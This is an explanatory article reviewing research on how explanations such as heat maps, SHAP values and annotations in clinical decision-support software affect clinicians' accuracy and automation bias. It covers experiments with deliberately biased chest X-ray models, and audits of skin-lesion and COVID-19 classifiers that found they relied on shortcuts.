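# Explanations in clinical decision support: their effect on accuracy and automation bias, and their use in regulation

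## Clinical decision support, explanations and automation bias

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice about diagnosis, prevention or treatment. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the US federal office for health information technology, lists order sets, reminders, guidelines and patient summaries as well as diagnostic support. Many of these tools simply match a patient's record against a written rule. Machine-learning systems are harder to follow. A model turns a scan or a set of laboratory values into advice, meaning its output for one patient, such as a diagnosis, risk score or dose, and the clinician usually cannot trace the steps in between.

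Developers therefore often add an explanation, which is anything on the screen meant to tell the user why the system gave its advice. A good explanation might let a doctor catch wrong advice before acting on it, or it might just make all advice more convincing, including wrong advice. Which of these happens matters to regulators as well as hospitals, because in the United States, whether CDS software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can review the basis of its advice.

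Three systems illustrate the range of clinical decision support. The first analyses images. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomised nearly 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI support for radiologists. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that cancer detection was 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and that AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%.

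The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a risk score from the hospital record to estimate whether a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed it before anyone evaluated it independently. Outside researchers then tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. Sánchez points out that clinicians see such alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot notice this kind of failure.

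Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a language-model assistant for dermatology questions, as a research tool (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*). It searches a database of guidelines, textbooks and case reports, searches again if it finds too little, and then writes an answer with linked citations.

### Kinds of explanation

A heat map, or saliency map, is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced a model's prediction. For example, a radiologist who sees a red patch over the lower left lung can check that area for an abnormality, but the map doesn't show how that area affected the prediction.

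Feature contributions serve a similar purpose for a score that a model calculates from many inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, takes the difference between a patient's prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. If the average risk is 8% and the patient's risk is 30%, SHAP might attribute 12 percentage points of the difference to lactate, 6 to temperature and 4 to heart rate.

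Similar-case explanations show earlier patients or images that the model computes to be similar to the present one, usually with their confirmed diagnoses. Clinicians already compare patients with earlier cases they remember, but the model may match cases on features that no clinician would think relevant.

A written rationale is text that a language model produces to support its answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, describes such rationales as a key strength of these models because physicians can use them to understand and verify a suggested diagnosis.

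Cited sources, such as guidelines or papers, let readers check a claim without knowing anything about the software, but only if they open them. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a study of fact-checking rather than medicine, describes an earlier question-answering experiment in which people clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. In the 2026 study, which put the evidence inside the task window, the 208 participants overwhelmingly named that evidence as the most useful information they had.

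Any of these explanations can be wrong in a way that the reader cannot see. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the model's output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia from a marker in the corner of the X-ray, because staff used the scanner with that marker mostly for very sick patients. A heat map highlighting the marker would be faithful, and it would be useful because it would look absurd enough for a sensible radiologist to discard the advice. A fluent paragraph about shadowing in the lower lobe would be plausible but would completely misdescribe the model. Clinicians can judge only plausibility by looking, because checking faithfulness requires tests on the model itself.

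The problem is worst for post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after an opaque model has made its prediction. Heat maps and SHAP values are usually post-hoc. Sánchez notes that such explanations only approximate the model's computation, that small changes to the input can alter them, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

Some models are simple enough to read directly. CURB-65, a bedside score for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and age 65 or over, so anyone can see why a patient scored three. Generalised additive models, which sum a separate curve for each input, are larger but still readable. Explanations of such models are faithful because they show the model's actual calculation, but a clinician can still rely too heavily on the score.

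### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, so that wrong advice causes errors the person would not have made alone. Human-factors researchers first described it in aviation. In its January 2026 guidance on decision support, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes two kinds of resulting error: commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, and omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. The agency adds that urgency makes the bias worse, because the user has no time to consider anything else.

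Medicine had evidence of this well before language models arrived. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes how prescribing alerts, meant as an extra layer of defence, can replace the clinician's own search for errors. It reports that researchers had tried exposing users to the system's failures, training them about the bias and prompting them to verify, all with little success. Some participants erred even after opening information that would have shown the automation to be wrong. If that holds generally, showing an explanation does not guarantee that anybody will use it.

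*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known clinical demonstration of automation bias. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings, which helps to determine the next step in care. With each mammogram they showed a suggested category, which they had chosen themselves but presented as the output of an AI system. The suggestions were always correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

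Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct, but for only 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%. Accuracy fell least among very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but they were still wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

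The interface also displayed its results as a heat map that could be switched off, according to a figure caption in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the Radiological Society of North America. Dratsch and colleagues did not set out to compare reading with and without the map, so their study doesn't show what effect it had. It does show that very heavy automation bias can occur even when the display includes an explanation. Dratsch nevertheless suggested teaching users about the system's reasoning as one possible safeguard, along with showing its confidence and making users feel accountable for their decisions.

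The size of the effect should be interpreted cautiously. Sánchez notes that the AI was simulated, that the readings had no consequences for patients, and that 12 errors in 40 cases is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Comparing right and wrong suggestions also does not show how many of the 12 mammograms the same radiologists would have rated correctly without a suggestion.

A later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, addressed that last gap by having nine readers judge the same 20 cases with and without AI. When the AI flagged an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it.

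Errors of omission can be just as large. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, the median sensitivity of ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service dropped from 71% unaided to 39% with AI on cancers the AI had failed to flag. These errors are not unique to AI advice, though. When another team gave physicians identical wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI or a human expert, the physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount.

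### Measuring reliance

Many studies measure only whether clinicians say they trust a system, which is an attitude, and not whether they rely on it, which is a behavior. A doctor may distrust a tool and follow it anyway because nothing better is available. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that the rate of agreement with the advice is also an inadequate measure, because it combines people whom the system persuaded with people who had already reached the same answer. They found 22 experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty of these tested novices, which means that much of the general literature on explanations provides little evidence about trained professionals.

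The remedy is to get an answer before showing the advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a sequence in which a person decides alone, sees the advice and decides again. They then set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agreed, since nobody can tell there whom the person relied on. Two measures come out of the disagreements:

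- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): among cases where the clinician was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the clinician switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): among cases where the clinician was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the clinician kept the right answer.

Someone who always follows the system's advice scores 100% on relative AI reliance (RAIR) and 0% on relative self-reliance (RSR), and someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Someone who follows all the good advice and rejects all the bad would score 100% on both.

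An invented example shows how the counting works. A clinician judges 100 yes-or-no cases alone, then sees the advice and answers again. A second clinician gives the same first answers and gets the same advice, but with an explanation.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases, advice only | Cases, advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 4 |
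| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 7 |
| Right | Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 10 |

With advice alone, RAIR is 12 / (12 + 8), or 60%, and RSR is 6 / (6 + 4), also 60%. With the explanation, RAIR rises to 16 / 20, or 80%, and RSR drops to 3 / 10, or 30%. The second clinician is better at accepting good advice but worse at refusing bad advice. Agreement with the system rises from 86% to 93%, and a vendor could truthfully present this as greater acceptance.

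Papers use different terms for these outcomes and count them differently. Overreliance usually means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. By that traditional definition, the first clinician overrelied in 14 cases, the 4 switches plus the 10 where clinician and system were both wrong from the start. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 4. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three sets of terms, one of which calls even a correct switch to correct advice "beneficial over-reliance". Comparing overreliance rates across studies therefore requires checking each study's definition.

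Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 199 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw the words that had influenced it. Explanations raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, while RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference well within chance. Participants who saw explanations were about 2.5 points more accurate than they had been unaided, while those who saw only the verdict were about 1.6 points less accurate. Trust ratings were nearly identical in the two groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the differences in RAIR or accuracy. The study demonstrates the method well, but its participants were laypeople doing a task with no stakes, and the RAIR result was right at the conventional threshold of significance.

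The method also has a drawback, because committing to an answer first may change how a person responds to advice, and in many clinics the advice is on the screen from the start.

### When an explanation improves accuracy

RAIR and RSR describe behaviour. To get from there to overall accuracy, one more number is necessary: how often the advice is right. Call that share p. Then

accuracy with help = p × (accuracy when advice is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when advice is wrong).

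In the invented table, the advice is right in 80 of 100 cases, so p is 0.8. The first clinician's final answer is correct in 72 of those 80 cases (90%) and in 6 of the other 20 (30%). The formula gives an accuracy of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%, compared with 70% when the clinician answers unaided.

Now suppose that an explanation adds x percentage points of accuracy when the advice is right and costs y points when it is wrong. The net change is px − (1 − p)y. That is positive only if

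p > y / (x + y).

For the second clinician, the explanation raises accuracy from 90% to 95% when the advice is right, so x is 5, and lowers it from 30% to 15% when the advice is wrong, so y is 15. The break-even point is 15 / 20, or 0.75. Since p is 0.8, the explanation raises overall accuracy, but only from 78% to 79%. At a hospital where the same software is right only 70% of the time, the same explanation would lower overall accuracy by one point.

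An average taken from an experiment can therefore mislead, because researchers studying wrong advice have to include a lot of it. Schemmer and colleagues made half the advice wrong, although their classifier was normally 86% accurate. If the rates for inexperienced readers in the mammography study held however often the suggestions were wrong, those readers would be right about 62% of the time with 30% of suggestions wrong and about 77% of the time with 5% wrong, even though they would be just as likely to follow a wrong suggestion in both settings.

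The probability that a system is correct, p, can also differ between its outputs. When the Epic Sepsis Model raises an alert, p is 0.12. An explanation that made staff more likely to believe these alerts would improve their overall accuracy on them only if it raised accuracy on true alerts by more than seven percentage points for every point it lowered accuracy on false ones.

The effect of an explanation also depends on the clinician's skill. Strong clinicians are already right on most of the cases where the advice is right, so the advice can correct few of their errors, and they have more correct answers to lose when it is wrong. An explanation that makes clinicians more likely to follow advice will therefore do the most harm to the best of them, unless their experience also makes them harder to persuade, as it did in the aneurysm study.

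An explanation can therefore raise average accuracy while increasing the worst kind of error, in which a clinician abandons a correct diagnosis. In the invented example, one more case in 100 comes out right, which a paper could report as a modest success. But the number of patients whose correct diagnosis was abandoned rises from 4 to 7. The three additional patients would have been diagnosed correctly without the system. Four mistakes corrected elsewhere offset these three errors because the formula counts every error equally, including a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy. Whether the trade is acceptable depends on what the errors are.

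*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals. Of the 13 that measured how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Only 13 of the 45 studies reported results separately for correct and incorrect advice, so for most of them we cannot tell whether the effects differed between the two.

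Better models would raise p, which would favour explanations if x and y stayed fixed, but they probably would not. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias, which makes clinicians less able to detect the remaining failures. So y may rise with p.

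## Heat maps on chest X-rays from a biased model

In their mammography study, Dratsch and colleagues chose which suggestions would be wrong. A real model can also make consistent errors for one kind of patient because of a flaw in its training data. If doctors have consistently underdiagnosed heart disease in women, for example, a model trained on their records may learn to do the same, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Explanations ought to be especially useful against such errors, because the model makes the same mistake for the same reason each time. A clinician who saw that reason on a heat map could learn to discount the model's advice for those patients.

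Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether clinicians use explanations to catch a model's errors. Regulatory guidance had recently called for explanations to protect against these errors, although nobody had established that they worked.

### How the experiment worked

The vignettes described hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer take in enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways usually caused by smoking. The three can look alike at the bedside but need different treatment, and some patients have more than one.

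The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from hospitals in 13 US states, with a median age of 34. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians first judged two patients without AI, as a baseline, and then six with a model's predictions on the screen. MDedge reports that a ninth vignette came with advice from a hypothetical colleague, and that the researchers scored accuracy as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments. Clinicians made three assessments per patient, one for each disease, so guessing yes or no at random would have scored about 50%.

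Three of the six AI vignettes showed predictions from a reasonably accurate standard model, and the other three showed predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. They randomised 226 clinicians to see a heat map with every prediction and 231 to see the predictions alone.

According to the trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, one biased model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure to patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, the usual threshold for obesity, and made standard predictions for the other two diseases. Such a model will sometimes be right, since obese patients do get heart failure, but its heart failure prediction for these patients doesn't depend on the state of their hearts. Other clinicians saw a model biased on pneumonia or on COPD. Each clinician saw only one bias, three times, which gave them at least some chance of noticing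 a pattern.

In the pneumonia version, the model relied on signs of the patient's age. Bones become less dense with age, which is visible on a chest X-ray. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a patient whom the model wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia. The heat map clearly highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density. Pneumonia is a lung infection, so this was about as clear a warning as a heat map can give, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

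### What happened to accuracy

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments, with a 95% confidence interval of 68.3% to 77.8%. Jabbour and colleagues measured every other result as a change from that baseline:

| Advice shown | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no heat map | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 | 75.9% |
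| Standard model, heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no heat map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 | 61.7% |
| Biased model, heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 | 63.9% |

The standard model improved accuracy a little, and the biased model reduced it by several times as much. Heat maps made little difference in either case. With the standard model they added 1.5 points, but the two confidence intervals overlap so much that this could easily be chance. With the biased model they recovered 2.3 points of the loss (the table's figures differ by 2.2 because of rounding), with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2.

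That last interval is compatible with a worthwhile benefit of up to about seven points, and also with a small harm. The study therefore doesn't prove that heat maps are useless, although people often cite it that way. The interval does rule out, with reasonable confidence, that heat maps made up for the accuracy lost to the biased model, which would have taken 11.3 points. The experiment counts against the hope that heat maps let clinicians catch a bad model. It doesn't support the worry that they make wrong advice more persuasive, since both estimates slightly favour them.

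The 11.3-point drop in accuracy may also understate the bias's effect on the clinicians. If the figure is an average over all three diseases, and the model was biased on only one, most of the drop presumably came from that disease. If accuracy on the other two had stayed at the baseline, accuracy on the third would have fallen by about 34 points.

On these estimates, the software without heat maps does more harm than good once more than about 20% of its predictions are biased (2.9 divided by the sum of 2.9 and 11.3). With heat maps, the break-even point rises to about 33%. This difference comes entirely from the two small improvements that chance could explain.

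### Why the heat maps did not rescue the clinicians

To benefit from a heat map that highlights bone, a clinician has to notice that the colour lies outside the lungs and take this as a sign that the prediction is unsound, rather than as noise at the edge of the image. She then has to set the prediction aside and rely on the rest of the case. If she fails at any of these steps, she is left where she would have been without the map.

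The second step was probably the hardest, because Healthcare Dive reported that nearly 67% of participants did not know AI models could be systematically biased. Someone who doesn't know that a model can use age as a shortcut for diagnosing pneumonia has no particular reason to connect a highlighted rib with a wrong diagnosis. She may even assume that the software has found something there that she can't see.

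The map also highlights the bone without indicating age, so the clinician has to work out what bone density has to do with pneumonia. An obesity bias would be even harder to recognise from an X-ray, because a highlighted area of soft tissue could mean several things. A clinician could have rejected the sentence "this patient's risk is high because her body mass index is over 30" much more easily.

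Jabbour and colleagues also suggested that images might be a poor way to describe what a model is doing and that text might work better. But a written explanation would help only if it accurately described what the model relied on. The researchers knew this about their biased models because they had built the bias in, but a hospital that buys a model does not have that knowledge.

Heat maps often fail technical tests of whether they reflect the model. In the pneumonia example, though, the map correctly showed what the model was relying on, so poor faithfulness cannot explain why clinicians accepted that diagnosis. However, an explanation can expose a fault only if it looks different when the model is working properly. If the standard model's maps also occasionally highlighted ribs and shoulders, clinicians would have had good reason to ignore colour outside the lungs.

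Lack of training is a more plausible explanation. The researchers suggested that clinicians might need more experience with explanations, and six vignettes give them very little. A radiologist who had seen several hundred maps from the same model would have a much better idea of what a normal one looks like. But the prescribing research found that earlier attempts to train people out of automation bias had little success, and clinicians in a busy hospital may not have time to learn to read the maps. The experiment cannot show whether training would help, because it randomised clinicians to heat maps and not to training.

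The setting was also artificial. The clinicians answered a survey, no patient depended on their answers, and half of the AI vignettes showed a biased model, which is probably far more than they would meet at work. The 11.3-point loss is therefore a poor guide to what would happen on a ward, where doctors might be more careful, or might be in a hurry and check less. The comparison between clinicians with and without heat maps is more reliable, because both groups worked under the same conditions. The setting could explain the disappointing result only if heat maps work better on a ward than in a survey. That is possible, but doctors on a ward usually have less time to study them.

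The baseline came from different patients, not from clinicians' first answers on the same patients, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated from the results. Clinicians who gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing the biased prediction may have abandoned a correct one or never formed one.

### Chest X-ray studies in which explanations helped

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, reported a more encouraging result. They recruited 223 physicians in the United States and Canada. Of these, 106 were radiologists and 117 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often have to read X-rays at night or at weekends with no radiologist available. Each physician reviewed eight chest X-rays with a short patient history, written findings and a suggested diagnosis. For half of the cases, arrows on the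 image marked the area that had supposedly determined the diagnosis.

The arrows raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66 percentage points (p = 0.042). The radiologists improved by 3.41 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.120), though they had little room to improve. When the advice was labelled as AI and included arrows, the radiologists were right in about 95% of cases and the non-radiologists in about 87%. On the one case that many participants got wrong, the arrows seemed to help the radiologists considerably too.

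However, the advice in this experiment was always correct, and the researchers counted physicians' agreement with the suggested diagnosis as accuracy. An arrow could therefore raise the score by helping a doctor see a small abnormality or merely by making the advice look more authoritative. In terms of the earlier formula, the experiment measured x, the gain when advice is right, but could not measure y, the loss when it is wrong.

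Gaube and colleagues explained that they used only correct advice because they wanted to test an ideal case and worried that one or two errors among only eight cases would make physicians dismiss the advice altogether. They also did not think their participants would have caught mistakes. In an earlier experiment with the same X-rays, physicians had often failed to reject wrong advice, and the two groups of physicians performed about equally well when given correct advice without arrows.

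The arrows also differed from the heat maps in the JAMA study because a senior radiologist who knew the diagnosis, not a model, placed them. Six more radiologists checked the materials. The arrows therefore show how much perfectly placed marks could help a doctor who has trouble finding things on an X-ray. A heat map from a real model will usually be vaguer and sometimes misplaced, which may partly explain why heat maps added only 1.5 points to the gain from the standard model's advice in the JAMA study, where the participants had a similar background to Gaube's non-radiologists.

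A team led from Johns Hopkins University then did include wrong advice. In 2022 it showed 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six cases and wrong for two, which the researchers chose at random. Every physician saw one of two kinds of explanation. Some saw a local explanation, which concerns the particular image, in this case a box drawn around the region behind the advice. Others saw a global explanation, which concerns how the system works in general. They were shown a typical X-ray of the suggested disease, with a note that the system had found the patient's image similar to it.

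| | Box on the image | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, boxes gave clearly better results than comparison images, especially for findings that are easy to miss. For example, 64% of physicians who saw a box with correct advice diagnosed a rib fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw a comparison image. When the advice was wrong, boxes gave slightly worse results, but the difference could have been due to chance, and the researchers warned that they had too few such cases to detect a real one. The results also varied by case. When the advice for a normal X-ray was pneumonia, 6 of 28 physicians with a box recognised that it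 was normal, compared with 11 of 28 with a comparison image. When the advice called the rib fracture a nodule, 6 of 27 physicians with a box diagnosed the fracture, compared with 2 of 31 without one.

Taken at face value, the averages favour boxes over comparison images whenever the advice is right more than a quarter of the time, which covers almost any realistic setting. Boxes add 7.5 points when the advice is right and subtract 2.5 when it is wrong. But the experiment had no group that saw advice without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

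The second row shows that physicians given wrong advice reached the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time, whichever explanation they saw. Most of these physicians were radiologists. To make the system realistic, the researchers had drawn the boxes for wrong advice by hand too, so physicians could not rely on an absurd box to reveal the error.

The team also measured how quickly a physician's final diagnosis came into line with the advice, which it called simple trust. Boxes increased simple trust by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. Doctors can agree quickly with correct advice without being careless, because a box around a real fracture helps them confirm it quickly. But wrong advice gave them nothing to confirm, so the finding suggests that boxes encouraged some physicians to accept advice without checking it. The accuracy figures for wrong advice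 were too uncertain to show a resulting loss of accuracy.

The physicians seemed unaware of this influence. They rated the two kinds of explanation about equally useful and were equally confident in their diagnoses with either. They also responded to the system's stated confidence, which the researchers had set at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. The researchers suggested that non-radiologists found high-confidence boxes especially persuasive, while radiologists were especially sceptical of low-confidence comparison images.

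### Annotated brain scans

*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, October 2026) reports on a trial in *The Lancet Digital Health* that seems to favour visual explanations more strongly. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) describes a matching design, so the two almost certainly report the same experiment.

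In 2023, 50 radiologists and 75 less experienced readers (other physicians and medical trainees) looked for bleeding inside the skull on 50 head CT scans. Each reader read every scan three times, in separate sessions and in random order: once without AI, once with only an AI prediction, and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI was right for 80% of cases. This design is stronger than those of the chest X-ray studies because it compares the same reader's answers on the same scan with and without AI, and tests the prediction without annotations as a separate condition.

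With correct, annotated advice, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). For a reader who is right 80% of the time unaided, that would raise accuracy to about 88%. Readers' confidence also rose slightly. They were 1.8 seconds faster per scan on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yesil suggests that checking the annotations took up the time the AI might have saved.

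The odds ratio compares correct annotated advice with no advice, so much of the gain could come from the correct prediction, which would have helped without any annotation. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues found better evidence for the annotations, which reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding. Readers also rated annotated advice as more useful than plain predictions. A doctor who cannot see a faint bleed may dismiss a correct prediction as a false alarm, and an annotation shows her where to look again.

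The trial's other main finding was that readers lost more accuracy through underreliance than through overreliance. This is a useful correction to research that has focused mostly on blind trust, but the result depends partly on how often the AI was right. With 50 scans, a reader had 40 chances to reject correct advice and only 10 to follow wrong advice. A reader who rejected 5 of the 40 and followed 4 of the 10 would lose more cases to underreliance, even though their error rate would be 12.5% when the AI was right and 40% when it was wrong.

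*Calibrating Reliance* found the same tendency in over 300 medical professionals across six diagnostic tasks, including knee MRI and heart tracings. AI advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points on average, and ignoring the advice was both the more common and the more serious mistake. But the participants had to answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them more attached to their own view.

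If underreliance is the bigger problem for a particular tool, an explanation that makes its advice more persuasive may be worth having even if it doesn't help clinicians spot errors. The annotated brain scans are explanations of this kind, as are the arrows and boxes on chest X-rays. This justification is much weaker than the one that prompted the JAMA study, because it depends on the model being right most of the time for the clinician's own patients. A hospital could not use it for older patients if its model had learned to treat old bones as a sign of pneumonia.

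Averages can also hide differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues gave clinicians image-based explanations with a model that estimates the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound scans. The explanations increased clinicians' confidence in the model but did not significantly change how much they relied on it, and some clinicians performed worse with explanations than without.

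## Checking whether an explanation reflects the model

The developers of an ordinary product often don't know which features it relies on, unlike the researchers who built the biased pneumonia model, so someone has to find out by experiment. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) did this for five systems that classify skin lesions from photographs, in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

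### An audit of five skin-lesion classifiers

A preprint of the study, *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, describes the systems. DeepDerm copies a well-known academic model and was trained on the same images. ModelDerm 2018 is also academic, and a later version has the CE mark that allows its sale in Europe. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection are smartphone apps for the public. SIIM-ISIC is a smaller copy of the model that won a 2020 melanoma competition. The developers of several other systems declined to share theirs.

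Each classifier had to distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions that look like it, such as moles. The team used ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which dermatologists take through a special magnifier. None of the classifiers performed satisfactorily on a further set of 282 photographs that they had not been trained on.

The first step was to make counterfactual images, which are altered versions of a real image that get a different answer from the classifier. A generator, meaning a network that produces images, learns to make them by trial and error. Write x for the original image, f for the classifier, G for the generator and c for the score that the team wants the classifier to give. Training pushes the generator towards three goals:

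- G(x, c) looks real to another network, which tries to tell generated images from real ones.
- f(G(x, c)) ≈ c, so the classifier gives the altered image the requested score.
- G(G(x, c), f(x)) ≈ x, so requesting the original score again brings back the original image. This stops the generator from simply drawing a different lesion.

The team made a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each image and compared them with each other, not with the original. Any blur that the generator adds to every image appears in both versions, so it is not mistaken for a feature the classifier uses. Each classifier needed its own generator for each type of image, and each of the ten generators took between a week and a month to train.

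Next, two dermatologists described what had changed between the images in each pair. The team kept only pairs that the classifier placed on opposite sides of its threshold and that neither dermatologist had rejected for visual flaws. This left 960 pairs, one per classifier for each of 192 original images and five classifiers. The dermatologists did not know which version was which or which classifier a pair came from. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma and listed the differences, at first in their own words and later mostly from a list built from those descriptions. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would take one dermatologist about 24 hours.

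| Feature | Effect on the classifiers' scores | Do dermatologists use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network | More malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Yes |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant | Yes |
| Brown spots on nearby skin | Depends on the classifier | Not in guidelines, though they can indicate sun exposure |
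| Pinker nearby skin | Depends on the classifier | No established use |
| Hair on nearby skin | Usually more benign on dermoscopic images | No established use |
| Darker nearby skin | More malignant | No established use |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, so the models relied heavily on a feature that dermatologists also look for. The most worrying difference was darker nearby skin. It was the second most common in ordinary photographs, and it appeared most often for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generator cannot separate dark skin from dim lighting, so the audit could not determine which one changed the score. Reliance on either could harm patients with dark skin, since many cameras are set up to reproduce light skin well.

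Heat maps would probably not have shown most of this. A lesion's darkness, colours and pigment network all occupy the same pixels, so a map would highlight the lesion whichever of them the model used. A pink tint covers the whole image, so a map could not tie it to one region.

Finally, DeGrave and colleagues tested one feature directly by tinting all 20,260 dermoscopic images, leaving everything but the colour unchanged, and running them through the classifiers again. Pinker images received more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant scores from Scanoma, as expected from the dermatologists' notes. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large enough that the lighting in the room could move a borderline lesion across the threshold.

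No reliable software existed for adding skin grooves or removing a pigment network without changing anything else, so the evidence for those features comes from the image pairs alone. The counts also don't measure how strongly a feature affects the score, because the dermatologists might miss a subtle change that has a large effect. And this method may never find a pattern that a classifier relies on if people have no word for it. Better image generators may make the images more realistic. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging* uses diffusion models, a newer kind of image generator, to generate counterfactuals for classifiers of eye disease.

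### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

The same laboratory had earlier found much cruder faults in models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Many published detectors had learned from COVID-19 images from one set of sources and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources, however irrelevant, would help them identify the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) trained models the same way and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals.

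They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above one without it. The main model's AUC was 0.992 on new images from its own sources but 0.76 on images from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5, so the model lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

Heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and, frequently, the small letters that radiographers use to mark left and right. The team then swapped these letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative patient and stayed above 98% for the positive patient. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the scores much less, which confirmed that the letters mattered.

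Cropping the letters out of the X-rays did not make the models work better at other hospitals, probably because the models could use other shortcuts, such as how the patient was positioned. Better training data did help: models trained on positive and negative images from the same hospitals over the same period had an AUC of 0.80 on outside images, compared with 0.70 for models trained on a dataset with about 20 times as many images.

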